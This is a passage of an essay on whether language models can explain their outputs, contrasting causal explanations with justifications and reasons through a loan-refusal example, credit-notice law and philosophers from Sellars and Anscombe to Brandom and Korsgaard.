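# Giving reasons and describing causes: whether language models can explain what they do

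## Saying what caused an output and saying what justified it

People who ask why a decision came out as it did may want to know what caused it or what justified it. A human decision-maker usually answers both questions together, and the difference seldom matters. It matters more with automated systems, because engineers can often trace what caused an output without finding anything that justified it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, will write a fluent justification for almost any answer, whether or not the considerations in it influenced that answer. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether such systems can explain what they do. Some philosophers hold that giving reasons requires a "second-order perspective", a view of one's own thinking, and that present systems lack one.

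Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to screen loan applications, and an applicant it refuses asks why. The bank can tell her that the model scored her below the pass mark because of her debt ratio, the share of her income that goes on existing debts. It can also justify the refusal by telling her that a high debt ratio is good evidence that a borrower will not repay, and that this is a fair ground for refusal. She can accept the causal explanation and still dispute whether the bank ought to consider debt ratios at all. She might reply to the justification, for example, that the ratio predicts badly for someone whose salary doubles next month.

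A causal answer can give very little information. Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank that replies only that the algorithm output a "no". That may well be a reason why the application failed, but it leaves what they call an explanatory gap between the system and the person. US credit law requires more detail, though still about causes. Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on refusal notices, a lender must disclose the main factors it actually scored, but need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a main factor, the lender must name it, even though she may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The CFPB allows lenders to choose the factors by finding where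 she fell furthest below the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a set of sample letters, lists the debt ratio almost word for word, as "Excessive obligations in relation to income". The sample letter for credit scoring adds that the points are based on the repayment histories of large numbers of customers. Citing this evidence starts a justification, but the letter gives no reason for using it against her.

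*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a philosophical study of what AI outputs mean, holds that if an AI system rates a woman called Lucie as high risk, she has a right to a justification of that claim. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) similarly concludes from EU law on credit scoring that a right to explanation has practical force only if it covers legal justification as well as the technical account.

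### Causes and kinds of reason

A **causal explanation** describes what produced an output or action, without claiming that the output or action was right. It is one kind of **first-order description**, which describes what a system did or what caused it, without assessing whether it was justified.

A **normative reason** is a consideration that counts in favour of a belief or action, whether or not anyone acts on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) reports that most contemporary philosophers contrast it with a **motivating reason**, the consideration in light of which an agent believed or acted. In its example, a finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. A corrupt minister might instead introduce it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her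 motivating reason, but it does not count in favour of the tax.

Motivating reasons also differ from the psychological facts that explain an action. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. She is faithful, so he has no normative reason to kill her, even if infidelity could count in favour of murder. The fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains the killing, but when he deliberates, he thinks about her conduct and hardly at all about his own beliefs.

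A **reason explanation** shows why an action or belief made sense from the agent's point of view. A human loan officer could give one by saying that she refused a loan because the applicant's debts were high, and she took high debts to make repayment unlikely. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (Graff, 2025) describes two requirements for such explanations on one family of philosophical views. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer accurately further questions about why the decision-maker saw the matter that way, and the listener must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Unlike a loan officer, a scoring formula does not seem to have such concerns and beliefs.

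Usage varies outside philosophy. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), a study of reason-giving in law, defines an explanation as an account of the main factors that led to a decision. A justification adds why the decision was right and just, so it includes the explanation. This fits a judge who writes an honest opinion, but it fits the loan example less well, because there the factors that caused the decision can be entirely different from the reasons that justify it.

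### A cause without a justification, and the reverse

Suppose the model marked the applicant down for her postcode. The bank could report this accurately without giving her any justification for the refusal.

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes a similar case in Finland. In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man buying building materials online. He had no record of missed payments, and the company did not look into his income. The scoring system gave him points for his place of residence, sex, age and mother tongue, based on how common bad credit records were in each group. He would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. When he asked the company to justify the refusal, it first replied that its decision required no justification, and only later described the scoring.

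Two Finnish authorities addressed the two questions separately. The Data Protection Ombudsman required a causal explanation by ordering the company to tell the man what logic the automated decision followed and what part it played in the refusal (European Data Protection Board, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*). In a decision of 21 March 2018, the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered whether such factors could justify a refusal at all. It found discrimination, prohibited the practice and backed the ban with a conditional fine of 100,000 euros.

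The tribunal held that nobody can infer a person's ability to repay from where he lives, even with statistical methods. A statistician might dispute that, but the justification in the loan example makes a claim about fairness as well as evidence, and a postcode could be good evidence and still be unfair to use. This is clearer with sex, since the scoring system docked men points because men default more often than women, and the tribunal still ruled the factor out without exceptions, according to FIN-FSA, the Finnish financial regulator. The regulator says lenders should instead use verified information about income and finances to judge whether customers are likely to meet their obligations, and lend only to those who are.

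Legal standards of fairness can change while the causes of a model's output stay the same. Since 21 July 2026, the CFPB's credit rule has reflected the agency's new position that the governing US statute does not authorise disparate-impact liability (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, 2026). This is liability for using a neutral-looking factor that falls harder on one group. A postcode factor can therefore gain or lose legal standing without any change in the model.

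In the reverse case, the applicant's debts really are crushing, but the model ignored them and refused her on her postcode alone. The bank could still tell her that debts like hers make repayment unlikely. That would be true and would justify a refusal, but her debts played no part in this one. A US lender who gave that answer would break the rule, because the reasons in the notice must describe the factors actually scored; the CFPB warns lenders against ticking the closest item on the form. People also give themselves reasons that would justify an action but did not cause it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone has two reasons to hoover early in the morning: she will lack time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She acts on only one, and we cannot tell which just from knowing that she has both.

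Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, base a policy on this distinction. They argue that effective explanations require motivating reasons, which present tools cannot provide, while justifications require only normative reasons. So people can trust a reliable model whose decisions they can justify even if nobody can explain it, much as they trust paracetamol, which researchers still do not fully understand. This may not be enough for the applicant. If the model refused her because of her postcode, it will also refuse her neighbour who has no debts, and nobody could predict that from a justification that cites debts. Babic and colleagues can partly answer this, because they tie justification to the whole distribution of benefits and harms from a model's use. A model that scored postcodes might well fail that test, but someone would first have to notice the pattern.

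### Three senses of "second-order perspective"

The forum essay *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* observes that before language models, people could hold anything that spoke and reasoned to account for both. Perhaps that is why a single phrase has seemed enough for several abilities that healthy adults have together, though at least three of them need to be distinguished.

**Self-monitoring** means representing one's own states and processes accurately. For example, a man notices that a tune has been running through his head since breakfast, and he correctly identifies where he picked it up. He had no reason that justified having the tune in his head, and nobody can require him to defend it or take it back.

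**Treating something as a reason** means being moved by a consideration because one takes it to support the conclusion. Suppose a woman on her way out sees dark clouds and picks up an umbrella. She isn't thinking about herself and has made no statement she would have to defend, but she takes the clouds as a sign of rain, so they do more than trigger a movement of her arm. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a contrasting case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a man who has a brute disposition to turn on radios but sees nothing good about doing so. He does not seem to act for a reason. Philosophers disagree about what "taking" amounts to. Some say it is a belief that the consideration is a normative reason, and others say it is more like perception. Critics object that young children and animals may act for reasons without being able to represent their actions as good.

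**Answerability** means being bound by what one has said, so that one must defend it or withdraw it when someone objects. Suppose a bank clerk signs a letter refusing a loan. She took no part in the decision, the applicant's debt ratio was never her reason for doing anything, and the letter doesn't mention her state of mind. Yet if the applicant produces a payslip showing that the figure is wrong, she has to defend the statement or withdraw it. She must weigh the payslip to do this well, so answerability rarely stays alone for long, but she is bound because she made the statement. The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars used the term "space of reasons" for the relations of justification in which people support, challenge and withdraw claims. Answerability also extends to later conduct. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out that people who give reasons for a decision often regulate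 their later conduct to fit them. A loan officer who has cited the debt ratio for one refusal will feel some pressure to apply the same ratio to the next applicant.

Each of the three senses needs its own test, because a good result on one would be little evidence about the other two. To test self-monitoring, a researcher compares a system's report about itself with an independent measurement of the state it describes. To test whether the system treats something as a reason, the researcher can leave a consideration in place but make it irrelevant to the conclusion, for instance by adding that a guarantor will cover the applicant's debts, and check whether the output changes accordingly. To test answerability, the researcher needs to raise objections in a conversation with the system.

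### How a language model produces an answer and an explanation

A bank's scoring model outputs only a number. Any explanation of that number has to come from staff or from a separate program, such as a feature-attribution tool, which estimates how much each input contributed. A language model can produce both an answer and an explanation of it.

A language model produces text by **next-token prediction**. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model computes these probabilities through many **layers**, stages of arithmetic that each take in long lists of numbers and pass on altered ones. The numbers that the layers produce for a particular text are the model's **activations**. Developers run an automatic procedure that adjusts the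 model's internal settings, over enormous quantities of text, until its predictions improve. Because nobody writes the rules that the layers follow, engineers can read every activation and still not know what most of them represent.

Many recent models write a **chain of thought**, intermediate text before the final answer. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the chain can affect the answer. But the procedure doesn't guarantee that it does, or that the chain mentions everything else that affected the answer.

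A **self-explanation** is a model's own statement, during or after answering, of why it answered as it did. Suppose the bank gives the loan file to a language model, which outputs "refuse", and the applicant asks why. The model continues a text that contains her file, the refusal and her question. It may write that her debt ratio is too high, and the sentence would look the same whether something from the original computation carried over or the model wrote it because people usually write such things about failed loan applications. The first is possible because activations for the earlier text remain available while the model produces later tokens.

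*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) treats justifications as products of the same process that produces other outputs, not of a separate faculty for explaining. On its account, a justification is correct if it fits the structure of the subject matter. The sentence about the debt ratio meets this standard because heavy debts do make default more likely, and it would do so even if the postcode had caused the model's output. The standard therefore suits normative reasons but doesn't identify the motivating reason, if there was one.

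### The strong and the weak form of the question

The strong form of the claim about second-order perspectives is that a system needs one to give any kind of explanation. Without one, it could not even explain that the debt ratio lowered the score; at most it could produce words that people then use to explain it. The weak form restricts the claim to reason explanations. A system without a second-order perspective could then give the applicant a true causal explanation of the refusal, but could not show her why refusing her made sense from its own point of view.

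The meaning of either form depends on what "second-order" means. If it means self-monitoring, the strong form looks doubtful, because a statistician can explain the bank's model by examining it and needs little insight into her own mind to do so. A defender could answer that she must at least stand by her account when a colleague objects. That may be true, but it is a claim about answerability rather than self-monitoring.

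Graff comes close to the weak form, doubting that the inner states of opaque models could ground the normative attitudes that motivating reasons involve, and concluding that causal explanation better describes what explanation tools provide. Manson (2004), in *Reason explanation*, raises a problem for one version of the weak form. Manson treats reason explanations as answers to a puzzled person's "why?", and as an exchange of first-order content between people who each have a point of view. "First-order" here means about the world rather than about anyone's thinking, but unlike a first-order description, this content includes judgements of what counts in favour of what. On this account, a loan officer who answers "your debts take up half your income" is talking about the applicant's debts. She need not mention or inspect her own mind, but she does have to treat the debts as a reason. The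 weak form could therefore be false as a claim about self-monitoring and still be true as a claim about treating something as a reason.

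## Philosophical arguments: how reasons differ from causes

A loan officer who cites an applicant's debts treats them as a reason for refusing. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about what this adds to the fact that the debts caused her to refuse. Wilfrid Sellars, and later John McDowell and Robert Brandom, started from knowledge and asked what makes a belief more than a reliable reaction to the world. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson asked what it takes for a person to act for a reason.

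### Sellars and the Myth of the Given

Anyone who justifies a claim by citing a second claim can be asked to justify the second, and then a third. Many empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience, thought that experience ends this series. On their view, a woman looking at a tomato is aware of red, and this awareness justifies her claim that the tomato is red without needing justification itself. Sellars, in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), called this idea the Myth of the Given. In one form of the myth, people can know some particular facts without inferring them or knowing anything else, and these facts are the final test of every other claim.

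He first attacks a version on which people directly sense "sense data", such as red patches in the visual field. Its classical defenders were committed to three claims:

- Sensing a red patch entails knowing, without inference, that the patch is red.
- Nobody has to learn to sense red patches; a newborn baby can do it.
- People do have to learn to know that something is red, because they must first learn to classify things.

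These claims cannot all be true. If sensing a red patch entails knowing that it is red, and sensing takes no learning, then knowing that it is red takes no learning either. A defender can deny that sensing entails knowing, but then sensations are no longer knowledge, even if nobody could know anything about colours without them. A defender can instead say that people learn to sense, but that would make sense data unlike ordinary tickles and itches. The remaining option is to say that classifying takes no learning, which goes against the empiricists' own view of concepts. Sellars does little more here than mention this conflict, so his argument works best against people who already think that classifying takes learning. Vinci (2017), in *The Missing Argument in Sellars's Case against Classical Sense Datum Theory*, draws on an earlier paper by Sellars to fill this gap.

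Sellars thought philosophers had blended two ideas. One comes from the science of perception, which uses sensations to explain why people have the experiences they do. The other comes from the theory of knowledge, which needs something that can serve as evidence. A sensation can help cause the belief that a tomato is red without being evidence for it.

Sellars then rejects an account of observation that doesn't rely on sense data. On this account, "This is green" expresses knowledge simply because the speaker reliably says it when looking at green objects in normal conditions, much as a thermometer reliably shows the temperature. Sellars objects that a report needs authority and that the speaker must recognise this authority. Reliability gives the report authority, because a listener can infer from it that something green is there, and a thermometer reading has authority in the same way.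 But the speaker must also know that his saying "This is green" is a reliable sign of green objects in normal conditions. It follows that nobody can know just one thing by observation, since each observation depends on general knowledge of which things are reliable signs of others.

This argument underlies Sellars's remark in section 36 that calling a state knowledge places it in the "logical space of reasons", the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically. A complete account of Jones's eyes, brain and verbal habits would therefore leave open whether he knows that the thing is green. Early in the essay, Sellars compares the attempt to analyse facts about knowledge entirely into other facts with the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed mistake of defining goodness in terms of what is merely the case.

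An obvious objection is that this view leads to a regress. To learn that his reports are reliable, Jones must have observed many green things, but on this view those observations were knowledge only if he already knew that his reports were reliable. Sellars replies that Jones did not need to know this at the time. As a boy he picked up the habit of saying "green" in front of green things, and his remarks did not yet express knowledge. As an adult he remembers those occasions and can cite them as evidence. This stops the regress, but it implies that small children and animals have no observational knowledge, and philosophers still dispute how much it requires Jones to reflect on his own thinking.

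A credit-scoring model, like a thermometer, can be a reliable indicator. If its record is good, an auditor can infer from a low score that the applicant is likely to default. But the model does not represent its own scores as reliable signs of anything, so by Sellars's standard it does not know that the applicant is a bad risk.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, found a divide in what people do similar to the one Sellars found in what they know. She defined intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social. Anscombe's definition doesn't rely on an extra feature that accompanies the action, and she argues that there is none.

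The definition threatens to be circular, because it uses the notion of a reason for acting that it is supposed to clarify. Anscombe deals with this by describing the cases in which a person rejects the question. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, sorts them into three kinds. In the first, the person did not know what he was doing. A man who sprays grass killer on his lawn, thinking it is weed killer, can say why he is spraying the lawn, but if asked why he is spraying grass killer, he can only express surprise. In the second, the movement was involuntary, like the jerk that sometimes goes through the body as someone falls asleep. In the third, the person answers with evidence or a mere cause. Someone who says he will go for a run, and supports this with evidence that he will, is making a prediction. To express an intention, he would have to say what is worthwhile about running.

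Someone who answers "for no particular reason" when asked why he did something still accepts the question, just as he would by answering "none" when asked how much money he has in his pocket.

Anscombe allows that mental events can cause what people do. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" correctly reports a mental cause, but being startled was not her reason for knocking it off. Someone who says "I killed him because he killed my brother" also cites a past event, but this event is his reason for acting. According to Anscombe, the difference is that the avenger thinks of his brother's death as a harm and of his own act as doing harm in return. She admits that the distinction is not always sharp, since "I put it down because he told me to" could give either a mental cause or a reason.

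She also ties having a reason to responding properly when someone challenges it. In her main example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house's tank to kill the people inside. If someone tells him that the pipe to the house has broken, and he agrees that pumping will no longer poison anybody, he cannot go on saying that he is pumping in order to poison them. An agent who does one thing for the sake of another has to treat "but that won't work" as incompatible with the intention, so in such cases treating something as a reason involves some readiness to give it up.

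In another of her examples, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has bought the wrong thing, but if the detective records that purchase as butter, the record is wrong. People who say what they are doing are usually in the shopper's position. They know what they are doing without watching themselves, and if their statement and action don't match, the fault can be in the action rather than the statement.

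Anscombe concluded that reasons are not causes of action. A motive interprets an action. Saying that a man did something out of love of truth explains how to see what he did, and it need not mention anything that happened in his mind beforehand. Singh illustrates Anscombe's view with someone who waves to get a friend's attention. This is the person's reason because they understood the wave as a way of getting attention, and that understanding is part of the action. Singh compares this to what Aristotle called a formal cause, the structure that makes a thing what it is.

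### Davidson's two reasons

By the early 1960s, many philosophers agreed with Anscombe that reasons are not causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they held that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not cite the decision as a cause of his kneeling. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives Davidson most of the credit for ending that consensus with a 1963 essay.

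The essay, which opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), accepts much of what Anscombe had said. A reason explains an action only if it leads us to see something the agent saw in the action. Davidson analyses such a reason as a pair of states, which he calls a primary reason: a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind, and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude can be a desire, a sense of duty or a passing whim. The pair explains the action only under some descriptions. Suppose a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. His wish for light explains why he flipped the switch, but it was not his reason for alerting the prowler, even though the two were the same action. Every reason justifies an action in a thin sense, because from the agent's point of view there was something to be said for it.

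But someone can have two reasons for an action and act on only one, like the person in the earlier example who hoovers early in the morning. Davidson imagines a person who poisons Charles. She wants to save him pain, and she also wants him out of the way. Either wish, with the belief that poison would fulfil it, makes sense of what she did. If she acted on only one, the fit between the act and her wishes cannot determine which, because the act fits both. Davidson answers that she acted on the wish that caused her to do it. He adds that she may be wrong about which wish this was, particularly if she would rather it had been the kinder one.

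Davidson presents this as the best available account of the word "because", so a rival account could weaken the argument. *Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* proposes one. A follower of Davidson has to explain why one reason rather than the other produced the action by saying that it was the stronger motive, and opponents can appeal to stronger motives too. That is fair, but opponents then need an account of strength that does not reduce to causation. If the stronger motive is the one without which the poisoner would have stayed at home, it looks a lot like a cause.

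Many philosophers also thought that causes require laws, and nobody knows a strict law connecting wishes with actions. Davidson replies that we often know a cause without knowing the law. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, but could not predict which blows will break which windows. The relevant law may not even be about rocks or windows. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, no scientist will look for a law about events reported on those pages. Similarly, the laws behind human actions might be neurological or chemical rather than about reasons. A neurologist could thus describe as brain activity the same event that a friend describes as wanting Charles out of the way.

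Giving one's own reason is usually different from describing a cause. Freitag (2024), in *Reasons and 'because'*, compares two remarks by Mary: "I go to London because John is there", and "I go to London because my XYZ-neurons have fired". The remark about neurons is a hypothesis about what caused her trip. Freitag argues that in the remark about John, Mary expresses the belief on which she bases her intention and offers no hypothesis about herself. Freitag infers, in agreement with Davidson, that this belief is her reason. Others hold that her reason is the fact that John is in London. On either view, the grammar of "because" does not show whether a speaker is reporting a cause or giving a reason.

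### The climber who lets go

Davidson himself showed in a 1973 essay that a reason must do more than cause an action to be the reason for which someone acted. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows he could be if he loosened his hold. The thought that he wants this, and could have it so easily, unnerves him so much that his hands slacken and the other man falls.

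The climber meets every condition in the 1963 account. He had a favourable attitude towards getting rid of the weight, he believed that loosening his hold would do it, and the two together caused him to loosen his hold. The same wish and belief would have been his reason if he had let go on purpose, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. His wish and belief caused what happened and had the right content to make sense of it, but they were not his reason, because he did not act for a reason. Philosophers call such routes from a wish to its fulfilment **deviant causal chains**.

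Some of these chains go wrong outside the agent. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample and kill the victim. The philosopher David Armstrong suggested that events must roughly follow the agent's plan. The killer planned for the bullet to hit the victim, so this requirement handles the case fairly well. It helps less with the climber, because he had made no plan and his case goes wrong before his hands move.

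One might require the wish and the belief to cause a further wish, to loosen his hold now, which then causes the movement. Davidson points out that this further wish might unnerve the climber too. The account has to say that the states cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is. In the introduction to the collection, he concedes that this contradicts a footnote in his 1963 essay, where he had been optimistic about finding a full set of sufficient conditions. He still thought that reasons are causes. Later philosophers in his tradition have tried to describe the right way in terms of dispositions, such as a disposition to respond to a consideration because of what it supports. Singh finds none of the solutions so far satisfying.

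Anscombe took Davidson's climber example as a sign that the whole causal approach was wrong. She replied that whatever causal link Davidson found, we could still ask whether the man acted for the sake of the end. If the reason is part of the action's own structure, no deviant causal chain can come between them. However, Singh notes that at least one critic thinks a similar problem arises for formal causes.

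Anscombe's view also has trouble with the poisoner. If only the agent's own understanding matters, a poisoner who sincerely thinks she acted out of mercy cannot be wrong about it. Anscombe denies that someone who cannot say why he acted might have had "a reason, if only he knew it", even if a psychoanalyst later persuades him to accept one. This is hard to believe, since people often seem to deceive themselves about their motives. Davidson has the better account of the poisoner, but his own example shows that the agent must also act in view of what the wish and belief support, in addition to their causing the action. Nobody has managed to define this further condition in purely causal terms.

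### McDowell's space of reasons and realm of law

McDowell calls section 36 an important moment in Sellars's essay, and he built much of *Mind and World* (1994) around it. He contrasts the space of reasons with the "realm of law", the kind of order that natural science describes. *Cogito and Homo sapiens* explains that relations in the space of reasons are normative, so we can assess them as correct or incorrect. An explanation in the realm of law shows that something is an instance of how things generally happen. For example, a bank might find that tired officers refuse more applicants. That could explain a particular refusal, but it would not show that the officer had any ground for it. An explanation in the space of reasons shows that she did more or less what she ought to have done, given how she saw the case.

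The contrast is between reasons and laws. *Self-Determining Subjectivity* reads McDowell as holding that reasons can be causes, so "cause" belongs in both the space of reasons and the realm of law. He can therefore agree with Davidson that one of the poisoner's wishes caused her to act, while insisting that the explanation works by showing why the act seemed worth doing to her.

McDowell mainly asks how the world can give people reasons for their beliefs. Wright (1996), in *Human Nature*, describes McDowell's starting point as a seesaw between two positions that both look hopeless. The first is the Given, on which the world supports people's beliefs by affecting their senses from outside the space of reasons. McDowell objects that such an effect can excuse a belief but cannot justify it. If a tornado drops a banished woman back inside her town, nobody can blame her for being there, but the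 tornado has not given her a right to be. The second position, which Davidson came to hold, is that only a belief can justify another belief. The world then causes beliefs but never supports them, and McDowell worries that thinking would lose its connection to what it is about.

McDowell's solution is to say that experience already involves concepts. A woman who sees that the traffic light is green takes in a fact, and that fact can be her reason for driving on. She can do this because her upbringing has given her what he calls a second nature, the trained ability to respond to reasons. This ability is natural for human beings even though the laws of physics do not describe it.

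McDowell describes two ways of making something intelligible, and mature human beings can plainly be understood in both ways. His view is hard to apply to an unfamiliar creature or machine, because it gives no test for whether the creature or machine responds to reasons or only behaves in a lawlike way that looks similar.

### Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons

Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and *Articulating Reasons* (2000), describes in more detail what a speaker has to be able to do. He compares a person who reports that things are red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever someone shows it something red. The parrot is as accurate as the person, but only the person knows what follows from the claim and what would justify it. She knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green, and that "it's scarlet" is a good reason for calling something red. For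 Brandom, understanding a concept means having a practical mastery of such inferences. Responding reliably isn't enough, since iron also does that when it rusts whenever it stays wet.

The rest of the account describes what happens when such a speaker makes a claim.

1. She undertakes a **commitment**, rather as someone does by signing a contract. She is committed to what follows from her claim as well, including consequences that she hasn't noticed.
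2. Others may ask whether she has **entitlement** to the commitment. She can show it by giving a reason, by pointing out that she was well placed to see, or by referring them to whoever told her. Many ordinary claims have entitlement by default until someone has grounds for a challenge, so the demand for reasons does not go on for ever.
3. Some claims exclude each other. Two claims are **incompatible** if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. She can commit herself to "it's red all over" and "it's green all over", as muddled people do, but she loses her entitlement to both until she gives one up.
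4. Everyone in the conversation **keeps score**. Each of them tracks what the others are committed and entitled to, and every new claim, challenge or withdrawal changes the score.

Different people's scores need not match, because what follows from a claim depends on what else is true. Suppose someone says of a berry, "It's red." If the berry is a raspberry, this supports "it's ripe". Blackberries turn black when they ripen, so a red blackberry is unripe. A listener who takes the berry for a raspberry will hold the speaker to the claim that it is ripe, while one who recognises it as a blackberry will hold her to the claim that it is unripe. Brandom calls such inferences material, meaning that they are good because of what "red", "raspberry" and "ripe" mean and don't need a hidden premise to make them formally valid. Further information can also defeat them. "It's red, so it's ripe" fails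 even for a raspberry if a red lamp is shining on it.

Brandom requires less of an observer than Sellars did. Sellars required Jones to know that his own reports were reliable. Brandom imagines an archaeologist who can tell Toltec from Aztec pottery by looking at it, but cannot say how and doesn't trust her own judgment. If her colleagues rightly treat her as reliable, they can credit her with knowledge. She must still know what follows from calling a fragment Toltec, a requirement that still excludes the parrot.

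Brandom extends the account to action. A man reasons, "Only opening my umbrella will keep me dry, so I shall open it." Davidson would say that a wish to stay dry is part of the reason. Brandom thinks the inference is good enough as it stands, and that talk of the man's wish makes explicit that he reasons in this way. The resulting intention is a practical commitment, and others can ask for reasons for it too.

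However, scorekeeping alone cannot explain why Davidson's poisoner acted. Scorekeepers can work out which acts each of her wishes would support and still not know which wish caused her to act. Brandom does need causes at the edges of the game, where what people perceive prompts them to make claims and the intentions they acknowledge prompt them to act. Some admirers of Sellars complain that Brandom leaves no real place for sensation. That absence also makes his account easier than most to apply to chatbots, which have conversations but may not feel anything.

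### What each view asks of a reason explanation

Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan to a man who has heavy debts and whose brother she dislikes. When asked why, she cites the debts. For Davidson, this is the right explanation only if her view of the debts caused the refusal in the right way. If her dislike was the only cause, the explanation is false, however sincerely she gives it. Anscombe would ask whether the debts show what the officer saw in refusing, and what she does when she learns that the man has paid them off. If the news makes no difference to her and she still refuses him, the debts were not her reason.

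Sellars would want her to be able to justify the claim that the man is a bad risk, which includes knowing that heavy debts are a reliable sign of default. McDowell asks that her explanation show the refusal as what the case called for, at least in her eyes. For Brandom, giving the explanation also commits her to answering the man if he produces evidence that the debts are not his.

They disagree about whether a reason has to be a cause. Davidson says it must be, Anscombe says it is not one, and McDowell allows that it can be. All five would still find something missing from an explanation that only traced causes. Davidson would be the most hopeful about a complete record of the officer's brain from the moment she opened the file, since he thinks one of the events in it may well be her reason at work. But the climber's record would also show a wish and a belief leading to the movement they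 favoured. To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to know what the officer took the debts to support, and a list of brain events, described only as brain events, does not include that.

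## Philosophical arguments: whether a reason-giver must reflect on its own thinking

A loan officer who refuses a man a loan because of his debts is thinking about his debts. Several philosophers have argued that she must also think about her own thinking, or at least be able to. Tyler Burge and Christine Korsgaard require this of people who assess their reasons, and Paul Boghossian seems to require it of anyone who draws a conclusion. Ernest Sosa makes the milder claim that reflection gives people a better kind of knowledge.

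### Burge and Korsgaard on stepping back

Burge is interested in critical reasoning, in which people are aware of their reasons as reasons and assess them. The officer reasons critically if she stops halfway through the file and asks whether she has good grounds for refusing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

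1. Critical reasoners make judgements about their own thoughts and about whether those thoughts are good reasons.
2. Nobody can make such judgements without knowing what the thoughts are.
3. So critical reasoners know their own thoughts.

Burge also thinks that this knowledge has to be unusually secure. Someone with good eyesight who is paying attention can still mistake a painted barn front for a barn because of unlucky circumstances. Burge calls such mistakes brute errors. According to *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, Burge argues that judgements about one's own thoughts must be immune to brute errors if they are to play their part in critical reasoning. The idea seems to be that an officer who finds her grounds for a belief inadequate has an immediate reason to revise it. She does not first have to establish that she holds the belief, as an outside observer would.

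Some self-knowledge may be secure but do little to help a person reason well. Burge points to judgements such as "I am thinking that water is wet", which are true whenever someone makes them, because making the judgement involves thinking the thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* raises the worry that such judgements give a person too little knowledge of his reasons to keep him from simple logical errors. Suppose a man moves, without knowing it, to a planet where a different liquid fills the lakes, and his word "water" slowly comes to mean that liquid. He might combine an old memory about water with a new belief about the other liquid and draw a conclusion that does not follow. His judgements about what he was thinking would all be true, but they would not help him notice the mistake.

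A simpler objection is that people can assess reasons without making judgements about their own thoughts. The officer can ask whether high debts are good evidence of default, which is a question about debts and borrowers. Burge himself limits the argument by allowing that young children and animals reason, though not critically. I think he establishes only that people who review their own beliefs have to know what those beliefs are.

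Korsgaard argues that people differ from other animals because they can turn their attention to an impulse and get some distance from it. An animal attends only to the world, and its desire moves it to act, whereas a person with the same desire can ask whether it is a reason to act. This argument does not require secure self-knowledge, and Korsgaard holds that people know their own minds no more certainly than they know anything else.

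1. People can attend to their impulses and ask whether an impulse is a reason.
2. While they are asking, the impulse cannot settle the matter, and they need a reason before they can go on.
3. An impulse gives them a reason only if they endorse it on reflection.
4. So people who reflect have reasons only through reflective endorsement.

The problem is knowing where reflection should stop. Korsgaard imagines a lawyer who could secretly destroy a valid will and so send much-needed money to medical research. The lawyer disapproves of doing this, but believes she disapproves only because such acts usually cause harm, and this one would not. She decides her disapproval is no reason to hold back, and feels inclined to do whatever is most useful. But then she can ask whether that inclination is a reason, and so on. Korsgaard answers that reflection ends in a principle that expresses how a person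 values herself, for instance as someone's friend or as a member of a religion.

Many philosophers reject the third premise. They would say that a drowning child gives a passer-by a reason to jump in, whatever the passer-by endorses. Even if Korsgaard is right about the third premise, the second applies only to someone who has started asking, so it leaves open whether a creature that never asks could act for reasons.

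*Universality and the Reflective Self*, a comment on Korsgaard, adds that people's awareness of their impulses creates the problem she describes only if they also have a kind of freedom, so that whatever they discover about themselves presents them with a new decision. A man who could feel a facial tic coming on and report it accurately every time, but could do nothing about it, would be monitoring himself without having anything to decide. Korsgaard's requirement is therefore closer to treating something as a reason than to self-monitoring, although for her the thing treated as a reason is an impulse of one's own.

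### Boghossian's taking condition

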